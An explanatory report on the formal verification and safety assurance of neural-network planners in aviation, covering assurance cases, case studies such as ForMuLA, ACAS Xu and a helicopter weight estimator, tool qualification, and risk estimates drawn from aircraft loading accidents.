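The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Airlift Challenge is a public test bed for algorithms that plan cargo deliveries. Each competitor's algorithm directs a fleet of simulated aircraft to collect cargo and deliver it on time, and has to reschedule when bad weather or breakdowns interrupt the plan. In the second competition, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024, an evaluator scored each entry on scenarios of increasing difficulty.

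The competition includes features that the smaller tasks leave out, such as a whole fleet, deadlines and sudden changes. A high score is evidence that an algorithm can keep cargo moving in these scenarios, but not that the aircraft would be safe to fly, because the simulator simplifies deliveries and does not cover where pallets sit inside an aircraft. An algorithm can also score well overall and still fail completely in a rare scenario.

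Researchers could still use the simulator to verify, for example, that aircraft never block each other indefinitely at a busy airport, or that the algorithm eventually either delivers each item or reports that it cannot. They would probably have to start with only a few aircraft, since each additional one multiplies the number of possible situations.

### What current tools can handle

The most mature tools check one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues compared these tools on ACAS Xu and simple control tasks, using fully connected ReLU networks. Tools based on bounds handled large numbers of checks better than exact solvers. They found no standard set of test problems for sequences of decisions, so it is hard to say which tool is best for them.

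Some newer tools map the region of inputs in which a policy chooses an unsafe action. This could help engineers decide which flights to exclude from a load planner's ODD. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region of a VCAS network. PREMAP, an approximate tool, found 91 percent of that region in 13 seconds. On a simulated lunar landing, it found 75 percent. An ODD that excluded only the region PREMAP mapped would therefore still contain unsafe inputs.

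A recurrent network carries a memory from one decision to the next, so the verifier has to work out which memories a real sequence of events could produce. Current methods tend to include impossible memories, which causes false alarms. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are hard to bound even for a single decision, as the VNN-COMP results showed. The one transformer verifier in the survey's comparison checks only the robustness of single decisions, and the researchers do not consider it ready for learned policies. They also list verifying teams of learned policies, such as one for each aircraft in a fleet, as an open problem.

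Progress on graph networks has been slow too. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues called them a major next step for predicate abstraction, but the 2026 version of their method still works with two layers of at most 64 ReLUs. Decima, with 140 unrolled layers, remains the best-documented verified graph network for planning, but the proofs cover only five decisions from one known set of jobs.

An airline could make verification easier by giving the network a smaller task. For example, a conventional solver might produce ten load plans that satisfy all the limits it checks, and a small network could choose among them using a few figures about each, such as fuel cost and expected loading time. The network would then have a fixed number of inputs and make only one decision per flight, and any plan it chose would satisfy those limits.

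## How a proof enters an assurance case

A proof about a learned planner shows what the network computes for a certain set of inputs, but an aviation authority wants to know whether a loaded aircraft is safe to fly. That also depends on many other facts, such as how accurate the scales are and whether the airline runs the same network that the engineers verified. Engineers set out these facts and the evidence for them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

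### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "the aircraft departs within its centre-of-gravity envelope". Engineers break it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test report, a proof or a calibration record. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not establish. A counter-argument, or defeater, is a reason a claim may be false or an argument may fail.

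The argument is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious. In an example from the ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that its training included examples deliberately altered to imitate harsh conditions, and the evidence shows that this training took place. Writing out the argument makes it clear that the evidence shows only that the engineers tried to make the system robust. An authority would still need test results or a proof to know whether they succeeded.

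Many engineers draw their assurance cases in goal structuring notation (GSN). *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) explains that rectangles hold claims, called goals, and parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how narrower goals support a broader one. Circles hold evidence, ovals hold assumptions, and rounded rectangles give context, such as the aircraft type. A diamond marks a part of the argument that still needs work.

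Even a complete assurance case does not prove its top claim, because the world is uncertain, people's knowledge of it is incomplete, and their methods, tools and reasoning may be flawed (Rushby 2017, slides). The evidence can at most strongly suggest that the claim is true, even when the case contains a mathematical proof.

### A load planner's argument

Suppose an airline wants a network to assign 26 pallets to the main deck of an MD-11. Its engineers take a typical load and define S as every load in which each pallet weighs within 100 kilograms of its typical weight. Property P requires the network's plan to put the centre of gravity at least 5 centimetres inside the envelope at every stage of the flight, calculated from the weights the network received. A verifier proves that the network meets P on S. This branch of the case then runs from the aircraft down to the proof:

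- Goal 1: The aircraft departs within its envelope and stays there until it lands.
  - Strategy: Consider the plan separately from anything that could make the loaded aircraft differ from it.
  - Goal 2: The plan for this flight is at least 5 centimetres inside the envelope.
    - Goal 3: The network meets P on S. Evidence: the verifier's proof.
    - Goal 4: This flight's measured weights lie in S. Evidence: an automatic comparison before every flight.
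  - Goal 5: Errors in weighing, packing, fuelling and loading move the centre of gravity by less than 5 centimetres.

The proof does not support Goal 5. The 5-centimetre margin covers one half-tonne weighing error, like the one in the earlier curtailment example. Two such errors move the centre of gravity by 7.5 centimetres, more than the margin allows. The airline therefore needs records of how accurate its scales are and how often ramp crews put a pallet in the wrong place.

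Goals 3 and 4 support Goal 2 only under four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| S is realistic | S varies the weights but leaves out a blocked position or a change of fuel | Comparison with a year of recorded flights |
| P captures the hazard | The plan is balanced in flight, but the aircraft tips onto its tail during loading | A hazard analysis by people who load aircraft |
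| The deployed network is the verified one | The supplier has installed a new version, or the airline's computer rounds differently | Version control, checksums and comparison of outputs |
| The verifier is right | A bug makes it report a false property as proved | Tool qualification, or a proof that a separate program has checked |

The comparison in Goal 4 makes one kind of unrealistic S harmless. If real loads rarely fall within 100 kilograms of the typical one, the software sends most flights to human planners. The airline then gains little from the network but takes no extra risk. The comparison does not help if S leaves out something that the comparison does not measure.

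Engineers have already had to deal with these four assumptions for simpler networks than a load planner.

### A realistic set: the ForMuLA study

In April 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of formal methods in learning assurance. According to EASA, the network they studied estimates how long the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, and ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance.

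*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) turns the estimator's requirements into properties, including stability, in EASA's sense, and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the estimated life should not go up when the trend in a condition indicator, a measurement that reflects wear, shifts towards greater wear. Monotonicity is closer to a safety requirement than stability is, because staff might leave a failing bearing in service if its estimated life rose as it wore out.

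Ladner and colleagues report that the public benchmark based on this work tests shifts of 5 to 20 percent. The benchmark also includes if-then properties, which require the output to stay within a given range whenever the inputs are within their own ranges.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability (objective LM-12 in Issue 02 of its concept paper), its robustness (LM-13) and whether it behaves as intended (LM-10). EASA says the project also looked at the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11). The team checked the quality of the data with statistical methods rather than proofs.

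Kirov and colleagues wanted the properties to hold for all inputs but checked them only around the points in the test data set, using a method that calculates bounds and simulations that search for violations. A conclusion about the whole operational design domain (ODD) therefore depends on how well the test points represent it, and the researchers left a mathematical limit on the resulting error to future work. For the load planner, the assumption that S is realistic would likewise need support from the work on data.

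EASA said in 2023 that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) released the trained estimators and properties for others to try. The best verifier in VNN-COMP 2026 solved every problem based on them.

Collins has since presented a way to cover the inputs between test points, in a session hosted by the software company MathWorks. The engineers divide the whole input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. The method requires a small number of inputs and a known correct answer to measure the error against. It would not work directly for a freighter load planner, which has up to 58 ULD weights as inputs and often many good plans for the same load.

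### The right property: the ACAS Xu hybrid

The ACAS Xu hybrid controller combines neural networks with an extract of the standard decision table. Its developers wrote an assurance case with 120 elements, organised around the objectives of the aircraft development guideline ARP4754A. They base the case on the argument that the table's decisions are the requirement, because authorities have recognised the table as part of a standard. They therefore have to prove that the networks' advisories are consistent with the table's in every box of encounters.

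This gives the property a clear source. The ten properties in the Reluplex study were not explicitly linked to the collision-avoidance standard, so the hybrid's designers consider them insufficient for certification.

The robustness branch starts from the claim that engineers should identify and mitigate real situations to which the networks are not robust. To identify them, the team first ran a fast bounding tool, which took about 15 minutes for each network design, and then ran exact solvers on the undecided boxes, which took 48 to 63 hours. To mitigate them, the system switches to the table in every box without a proof. A failed proof therefore increases memory use but does not weaken the safety argument.

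The team also included the defeater that agreement with the standard table may not be enough to show that the system is acceptable, because nobody can trace a network's behaviour back to its design. They answered it by comparing the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters. But this comparison cannot reveal an error that both share, so the case still needs separate evidence that the table is safe.

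*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops the case into reusable patterns based on the draft of ED-324, the future industry standard. According to the paper, these patterns may have to change to fit the final version. Christensen and colleagues point out that the team did not release the implementation, so outsiders can follow the argument but cannot reproduce its evidence.

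No table of correct plans exists for a load planner, but the aircraft's flight manual gives written limits. Engineers can take most of property P from those limits, which makes this assumption easier to support for cargo than for collision avoidance. They still have to find hazards the limits do not cover, such as tipping during loading.

### The same network: a helicopter weight estimator

A proof about the trained network supports the assurance case only if the airline's computer produces the same outputs as that network. The most detailed public example of how to show this is *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA.

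Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight, so operators add up cautious figures for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. The network instead estimates the weight during take-off from 25 readings, taken half a second apart, of 14 flight parameters such as speed, altitude and engine power. Possible uses include terrain warnings and maintenance planning. The researchers assumed a development assurance level (DAL) of C and ran the network on two kinds of aircraft processor.

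| Requirement | How the researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 2,110 test samples | 1.9% |
| Average error below 3.15% on all flights in the ODD, with 99% confidence | 10,000 random resamplings of the test errors | Below 2% |
| The smallest possible change in the inputs moves the scaled output by less than 0.001 | Sampled inputs and resampling | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating-point numbers |
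| No calculation inside the network exceeds its permitted range | Interval bounds, calculated by the tool autoLiRPA | Proved |
| The deployed network gives exactly the same output as the trained one | Comparison on the test set in nine configurations | Eight passed, one failed |

Only the check on internal ranges is a proof, and it does not show that the estimated weight is right. The check uses interval bounds, which are often too loose to prove interesting properties, but here they only had to show that every number fits into the space the computer reserves for it. Even so, the researchers first had to replace functions in the network whose output could grow without limit with ones that stay between 0 and 1. They noted that such a change may require further training.

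The stability requirement applies to every possible input, but the researchers checked it only on samples, so their evidence does not show that the requirement always holds. The accuracy requirement limits only the average error. For a 10-tonne helicopter, an average error of 1.9 percent is 190 kilograms, and the error on a single take-off could be much larger.

The configuration that failed the comparison used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and rounds once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting disabled that instruction, and the outputs matched. Because the researchers required exact equality, they could apply the trained network's accuracy results to the deployed one without arguing about how much difference is acceptable. But they checked equality only on the test set and did not prove it for all inputs.

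Their design also makes retraining easier. The parameters are in a separate file, which the aircraft's computer checks for corruption before it runs the network. The program must work safely with any parameters below a set limit on their size, so a retrained network whose parameters stay within this limit can use the same program, with the same evidence. An airline could store its load planner's parameters in the same way, but after each retraining it would still have to prove P again and repeat the tests of the plans.

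### Qualifying the verifier

Valot and colleagues produced part of their program with a qualified code generator, so they did not have to test the generated code in detail. DO-330, the guideline for such tools, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The software guideline DO-178C sets the level according to the DAL of the software and what an error in the tool could do.

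| DAL of the software | Tool that could put an error into the software | Verification tool that also replaces other work | Other verification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural-network verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft. At DAL C it would need TQL-5, which mainly requires the user to state what the tool must do and show by testing that it does so. At DAL A or B, it would need TQL-4 if the manufacturer used a proof to justify dropping other checks. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the developers specified and built the tool, which would be hard to provide for a university team that rewrites its verifier for each year's competition.

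Problems with known answers, such as the logic puzzles and hidden counterexamples in VNN-COMP, would be a good start for testing a verifier. But a verifier could pass all these tests and still report a false proof on the next network. If the verifier writes out its proofs, the manufacturer can qualify a small proof checker instead of the verifier. The manufacturer then needs separate evidence that the equations in the proof correctly describe the network and the property.

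Aviation also has guidance on using proofs in place of some conventional checks. EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) sets out how developers' tasks and evidence change when they use formal methods. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) discusses how developers can claim credit for proofs about the compiled program. This matters because most neural-network verifiers analyse a file that describes the network, not the compiled program. Neither document deals specifically with neural networks. An airline could apply the same ideas to an office load planner, although DO-178C covers only software on board aircraft.

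### Frameworks for the whole argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, guides engineers through six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own part of the assurance case, and engineers return to an earlier stage if they find, for example, that the model does not meet a requirement. The method was designed for supervised learning.

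*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. The data stage changes most. A policy generates its data as it acts, so engineers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of collecting fixed data sets. They judge a simulator by the standards AMLAS uses for data. For a load planner, the simulator would have to calculate the balance correctly, cover the whole ODD, present inputs as the real terminal does and produce enough rare loads.

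The requirements stage changes too. Engineers often cannot tell whether a single action is safe without seeing what follows, so they have to state requirements for the whole sequence of actions, as with a planner that places pallets one by one.

One research example is a wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to avoid an obstacle, spend little time in eight unsafe zones and arrive before its energy runs out. A hazard analysis found that a total of about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones over the mission could put the goods at substantial risk. The resulting requirement is that the vehicle will not be "in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps", which does not specify a total across zones. A vehicle that spent 15 steps in each of three zones could meet this requirement and still damage the goods. The collision requirement includes a probability of 0.1, presumably the highest acceptable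 chance of hitting the obstacle, but the wording is unclear. A verifier would check whichever version an engineer entered, so someone has to compare each formal property with the original hazard.

Bragg and Habli's earlier argument covers systems that keep learning in service. Its top goal is that the system is acceptably safe. The claims below that goal are that the current configuration is safe, that the system can change its behaviour safely, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. Most of these claims are still undeveloped. Bragg and Habli also warn that too many constraints can make a system less safe by preventing it from learning a better response.

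EASA currently accepts only models that stay frozen in service, so a load planner would not need the claim about changing its behaviour. The fail-safe claims are still useful. The fail-safe state could be human staff planning the flight, and the airline would have to show that they can take over with half an hour left before departure.

The FAA and NASA are considering a more general approach, called Overarching Properties, for approving software that existing guidelines do not suit. It requires a product to have three properties. Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do. Correctness means that the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect on safety.

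*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a hypothetical system. Networks use camera images to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway's centre line, and an autopilot steers the aircraft to the centre after touchdown. The team assessed possible failures of the whole system, the part that detects the runway, and the network. They also placed a requirement on the flight management system that receives the network's estimates.

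The FAA funded this research, but the report is not FAA policy. The team assumed DAL A to make the example demanding. When they chose among four candidate systems, they gave "publishability" a weight of 9 and safety criticality a weight of 1. Their report shows how to organise an argument at DAL A, but it is not evidence that a real network could meet that level.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because engineers cannot identify which parameters go beyond the requirements. They can look for unwanted behaviour instead. For instance, a load planner might learn to respond to the flight number, which should not affect where a pallet goes. A proof that changing only the flight number never changes the plan would be useful evidence of innocuity.

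| Framework | How it organises the argument | Where the proof of P on S fits | Main limit for a load planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Six stages of development | Verification stage | Designed for supervised learning |
| AMLAS-RL | The same stages, with plans instead of data sets | Verification stage | Worked example is a small simulated vehicle |
| Bragg and Habli | Safe operation, safe change and fail-safe states | Claim that the current configuration is safe | Most of the claims are undeveloped |
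| Overarching Properties | Intent, correctness and innocuity | Correctness | This version covers only supervised learning |

An airline's engineers could use AMLAS or AMLAS-RL to determine what evidence to collect at each stage, and reviewers could then assess the finished planner against the three Overarching Properties.

### Confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them usually want an authority to approve the system. A proof can make this problem worse. If the verifier times out, engineers can shrink S until it succeeds, and if P fails, they can choose a weaker property. Every statement in the finished case may then be true, even though the case omits the most important results.

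One remedy is to make people argue against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe Assurance 2.0, an approach in which engineers systematically search for and record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. They must then either refute each one or change the system or the case. They keep answered defeaters on record so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see how it was resolved. Engineers can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. For the load planner, it would argue that the aircraft can depart outside its envelope, perhaps because the network and the program that checks its plans both use the same wrong database entry.

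Verifiers suit this work because they can search for violations of any property that engineers think of. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins engineers used the Marabou verifier on a collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, as expected, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A team that had checked only the same-direction case could have reported a true and reassuring result while missing the problem with oncoming aircraft.

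Independent review also helps. In AMLAS-RL, a separate team writes the verification plan, so the people who trained the policy do not choose all the tests it has to pass. Reviewers of a load planner should also see a log of every property and version of S the engineers tried, including attempts that timed out or failed. Without this log, they cannot tell whether the engineers chose S because it matches real flights or because it made the proof succeed.

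A third reply is to assess how much confidence the case deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby examine its logical soundness, its probabilities, the counter-arguments and the remaining risks. Suppose reviewers are 99 percent confident in each of the load planner's four assumptions. Their doubts add up to at most 4 percent, so they can be at least 96 percent confident that all four hold. The certainty of the proof cannot raise that figure. If they are only 90 percent confident that S is realistic, and still 99 percent confident in each of the other three assumptions, the total doubt can reach 13 percent, and a better verifier would hardly reduce it.

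Such percentages are judgements, and an optimistic team will choose optimistic ones. They are more useful for deciding which assumption needs more evidence than for showing that a system meets a numerical safety target. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse why safety arguments for AI-based systems are uncertain and propose additions to conventional methods. They expect these additions, used together, to close only part of the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

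## From a verified input range to the risk of a flight

A robustness proof covers every input in the perturbation set S, but it does not give the probability that a flight will come to harm. To estimate that probability, an airline also has to know how often things go wrong outside the network, because the proof removes only one cause of harm from the estimate.

### A bound on the chance of harm

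Suppose engineers have proved that a load planner's output satisfies property P for every input in S. Four things can still go wrong on a particular flight:

- **Outside S:** the input is not in S, so the proof does not apply.
- **Wrong input:** the input is in S, but the loaded aircraft differs from what the input and the plan describe.
- **Wrong property:** the plan satisfies P, but P leaves out the hazard.
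- **Different program:** the running system does not behave as the proof promises, perhaps because the supplier has changed it or the verifier made an error.

If none of these happens, the aircraft matches a plan that satisfies P, and P rules out the hazard. Every flight that comes to harm through its loading therefore involves at least one of the four. Writing Pr for probability,

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(harm and outside S) + Pr(harm and wrong input) + Pr(harm and wrong property) + Pr(harm and different program).

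The sum may count a flight twice if two things go wrong on it, so it can overstate the risk but not understate it. It holds whether or not the four causes are independent. Engineers can split each term into two rates that are easier to estimate, for example

Pr(harm and wrong input) = Pr(wrong input) × Pr(harm, given a wrong input).

Without the proof, the sum would need a fifth term for flights on which the network violates P even though its input is in S and nothing else goes wrong. The proof makes that term zero. How much this helps depends on how large the term was compared with the other four.

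### A pallet in the wrong hold

In the earlier two-hold example, the proof showed that the network's estimate of the imbalance stays within a limit of 2.5 tonnes for declared loads of 10 tonnes each and errors of up to 10 percent.

Suppose the ramp crew puts a 3-tonne pallet in the aft hold instead of the forward one. The forward hold now contains 7 tonnes and the aft hold 13, but the network still receives 10 tonnes for each and outputs zero. The network's calculation is correct and the proof still holds, but the actual imbalance is 6 tonnes, more than twice the limit.

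A wider verified range would not help. This network is simple enough for engineers to prove that it calculates the difference correctly for every possible pair of loads, but it would still receive 10 and 10 as its inputs.

Suppose crews misplace a pallet like this on 1 in 2,000 flights, and 1 in 50 of those errors goes undetected and causes harm. Both rates are invented for illustration. The risk from this cause alone is then

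1/2,000 × 1/50 = 1/100,000 per flight.

For ten-hour flights, that is one in a million per flight hour, or 1,000 times the quantitative safety objective for a catastrophic failure of onboard equipment.

We can use the same kind of arithmetic to estimate how much a proof reduces risk. Suppose that, before the proof, the network violated P on 1 in 10,000 flights with inputs in S, and that 1 in 50 of those plans caused harm. That adds 2 harmful flights per million to the 10 per million from misplaced pallets. The proof would cut the total from 12 to 10, while halving the share of misplaced pallets that go undetected would cut it to 7 without any proof.

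The second rate is harder to estimate because an airline can't count the misplaced pallets that nobody finds. Two separate checks can give a rough estimate. If one check finds 90 misplaced pallets, another finds 80, and 72 pallets are in both counts, the overlap suggests that there were 90 × 80 / 72 = 100 in total. Together the checks found 98 different pallets, so both missed about two. This method works only if the checks miss pallets independently.

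### Loading and weight errors on real flights

Four well-documented cases show which parts of the sum matter in practice.

On 29 April 2013, a National Airlines Boeing 747 freighter climbed steeply after take-off from Bagram in Afghanistan, stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. It carried five armoured vehicles that were too large for ULDs, so the crew had strapped them to the main deck. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Steep Climb and Uncontrolled Descent During Takeoff* (2015), at least the rearmost vehicle broke loose, moved into the tail and damaged two hydraulic systems and the mechanism that positions the horizontal stabiliser. The loadmaster had called for 24 straps on that vehicle, but Boeing later calculated that a vehicle of the same type needed about 60.

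Simulations suggested that damage to the aircraft, rather than the shift in balance alone, caused the accident. Moving the rear vehicle to the tail shifted the centre of gravity from 31.7 to 34.9 percent, but the simulated aircraft could still return to level within six seconds, even with three hydraulic systems out of action. With all the hydraulics working, it remained controllable after all five vehicles slid back and the centre of gravity reached 56 percent. The simulations reproduced the accident when the rear vehicle also disabled the stabiliser, or when four or five vehicles moved and at least two hydraulic systems failed.

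A proof that the planned centre of gravity stayed inside the envelope could therefore have been correct without covering the hazard. P would also have had to cover how the crew secured the cargo. Even then, engineers who took P from the airline's manual would have proved the wrong property, because the manual left out the manufacturers' restraint data and contained unsafe methods. A planner with the right limits should have refused the load, since Boeing found no way to carry the three heavier vehicles on such pallets without exceeding the strength of the floor.

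Emirates flight 407 is a clearer case of a wrong input. On 20 March 2009, its crew was preparing an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board for take-off from Melbourne. The first officer meant to enter a weight of 362.9 tonnes into the laptop that calculates take-off speeds and thrust, but typed 262.9, so the laptop produced figures for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft left the ground only beyond the runway's end, after the captain had applied full thrust. It hit a light and several antennae before returning to land safely.

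The ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, describes four chances to catch the mistake:

- The captain checked the laptop's figures but did not notice the wrong weight.
- The pilots left out a spoken comparison between the weights in the laptop and the aircraft's flight computer.
- In a later comparison, the first officer read 326.9 from the flight plan, took it for a copying error and changed it to 362.9.
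- The two computers gave 265 and 225 knots for a speed that should have matched within 2 knots, but the captain accepted it.

If each check independently missed one error in ten, all four together would miss only one in 10,000. On this flight, distraction and the expectation that the numbers would agree weakened several checks at once. The ATSB also cites studies that found at least one serious event a year involving wrong take-off figures. The worst was the crash of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, which killed all seven crew members.

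No robustness proof would have caught the typing error. The true weight was far more than 10 percent above the typed one. Extending the range to include it would have made any useful property false, because an aircraft of 363 tonnes needs more thrust and a higher take-off speed than one of 263 tonnes, and the laptop's output should differ accordingly. Checking that the input lay within the operational design domain (ODD) might not have helped either. The investigators found that the crew flew at such varied weights that the wrong figures did not look unreasonable.

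The TUI case involved a much smaller error. On 21 July 2020, a Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Majorca weighing 1,244 kilograms more than its load sheet showed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) traced this to an upgrade of the check-in system. Programmers had written the software in a country where "Miss" meant a child, so it gave 38 women a standard weight of 35 kilograms instead of 69. The pilots noticed that the load sheet listed 65 children while the flight plan listed 29, but they found the difference plausible because many passengers had been changing their plans during the pandemic.

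Safety was not at risk, partly by luck. The pilots had allowed for a 5-knot tailwind, but the air was calm, so their engine setting of 88.3 percent was just above the 88.2 percent that the true weight required.

If engineers had proved that the take-off settings stayed safe for errors of up to 10 percent in total weight, the proof would have shown that this error was harmless, though it would not have detected it. A proof for errors of up to 10 percent in each passenger's weight would not have applied, because 38 of the weights were wrong by about half.

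The errors also all went in the same direction. A formal proof covers this because S includes the case in which every weight is too low at once. A statistical test that draws each error independently would rarely produce that case. If 38 passengers' weights were each wrong by 34 kilograms, up or down at random, the errors would largely cancel and typically total about 210 kilograms.

A software fault also led to two tail strikes on 26 January 2023, when two Alaska Airlines Boeing 737s bound for Hawaii scraped their tails on the runway in Seattle within six minutes of each other. *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to 'Pull the Plug'*, a Seattle Times article republished by AviationPros, traces the fault to an update to the software that sends take-off data to the cockpit. An unnamed Alaska captain put the weight error at 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. The airline had 727 flights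 that day, and 30 took off with wrong data. Some crews noticed that the weights looked wrong and alerted the airline, which halted departures for 22 minutes and switched to manual requests for the data. The two aircraft that scraped their tails had taken off within the required safety margins.

The supplier had tested the update at length, but the bug appeared only when many aircraft used the system at once. A verifier that checks one calculation at a time could not have found it. If a network had calculated the thrust from those weights, it could have been proved robust and still have received the wrong figures.

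| Case | Weight used | Correct weight | Error | Main term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Airlines 102 | 306.3 t | 310.7 t | 1.4% | Wrong property |
| Emirates 407 | 262.9 t | 362.9 t | 28% | Wrong input |
| TUI, Birmingham | 64.9 t | 66.1 t | 1.9% | Wrong input |
| Alaska Airlines, Seattle | 9 to 14 t too low | About 68 to 77 t | 12 to 20% | Wrong input |

The National Airlines flight, the fatal accident among the four, also had a weight error, because the crew's figure did not fully account for the pallets and straps. This error was the smallest of the four and well within a 10 percent range. A robustness proof would have covered it, but not the error that caused the accident.

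### From a safety target to an error rate

Engineers can also start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how often the network can be wrong without exceeding it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a clear worked example for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks camera images for the sign, and a simple rule combines its outputs.

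A failed warning would be minor, because the pilots are also watching for signs. An earlier safety assessment set a limit of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missed signs. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight gives a target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

The system has time to examine 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and it confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of missing the sign altogether is

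Pr(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the target when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000, a quarter of the target.

The next question is how many test images engineers need to show that the true miss rate is below 0.124. Pai uses half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as the tolerance ε, which is 0.012, and accepts a chance δ of 1 in 1,000 that the test misleads. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

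n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²),

or 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution.

The weak point is the assumption that the network's answers for the 12 images are independent. All 12 show the same sign through the same camera within a few seconds. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then means the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

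Much weaker dependence is enough to invalidate the result. Suppose a dirty lens affects 1 percent of approaches and makes the network miss the sign in 90 percent of those images. On all other approaches, the network misses the sign in 9.2 percent of images. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, so the network meets the requirement, but the system misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

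Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and says the formula should be used only to set requirements. Engineers must then verify the system with realistic, dependent images. This division of work is reasonable. Pai also argues that the requirements are the minimum needed, because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. The examples above weaken that argument, because a network can meet the requirement for single images while the system fails the requirement for whole approaches.

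Dependence also affects the sample size. If engineers count all 12 images from each approach, they will have 26,393 images after about 2,200 approaches, but far fewer independent samples. It is simpler to count each approach as one sample. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system meets the target of 2 in 10,000. Engineers would not have to assume anything about how images within an approach are related.

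For a load planner, the natural unit to count is a whole flight. The 26 placements on a main deck depend on one another, so counting them as 26 independent successes would greatly overstate the evidence.

Pai's requirements also leave out false alarms, and the derivation does not yet cover robustness. Pai suggests splitting the permitted error rate between failures caused by disturbed or abnormal inputs and ordinary errors on new inputs. Engineers would then have to estimate separately how often disturbed inputs occur, because a robustness proof does not include that estimate.

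### Weighting failures by how often they occur

A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure probability. The chance lies in which inputs arrive. Pai defines the failure probability as

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), over every input x for which the network's answer is wrong.

The probabilities Pr(x) make up the operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Pai, Dong, Huang and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to define measures of reliability and robustness for neural-network classifiers.

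An airline cannot list every input, but it can divide the ODD into groups of similar flights. If wᵢ is the share of flights in group i and λᵢ is the failure rate within that group, then

Pr(failure) = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

The local evidence goes into λ. If a proof covers every input in a group, λ is zero for the failure the proof rules out. Otherwise, engineers have to estimate λ from tests. Illustrative figures for a freighter load planner might be:

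| Type of load | Share of flights | Evidence | Plans that break a limit | Contribution per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pallets | 97.9% | Proof for the whole group | None | 0 |
| One very heavy pallet | 2% | Many tests | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Several very heavy pallets and dangerous goods | 0.1% | Few tests | 1 in 200 | 5 |

The proof covers almost every flight, but seven flights per million still get a plan that breaks a limit, mostly in the rarest group. If that group's share rises to 0.3 percent before Christmas, the total rises to 17 per million, even with the same network. An airline therefore has to keep measuring the profile after the planner enters service.

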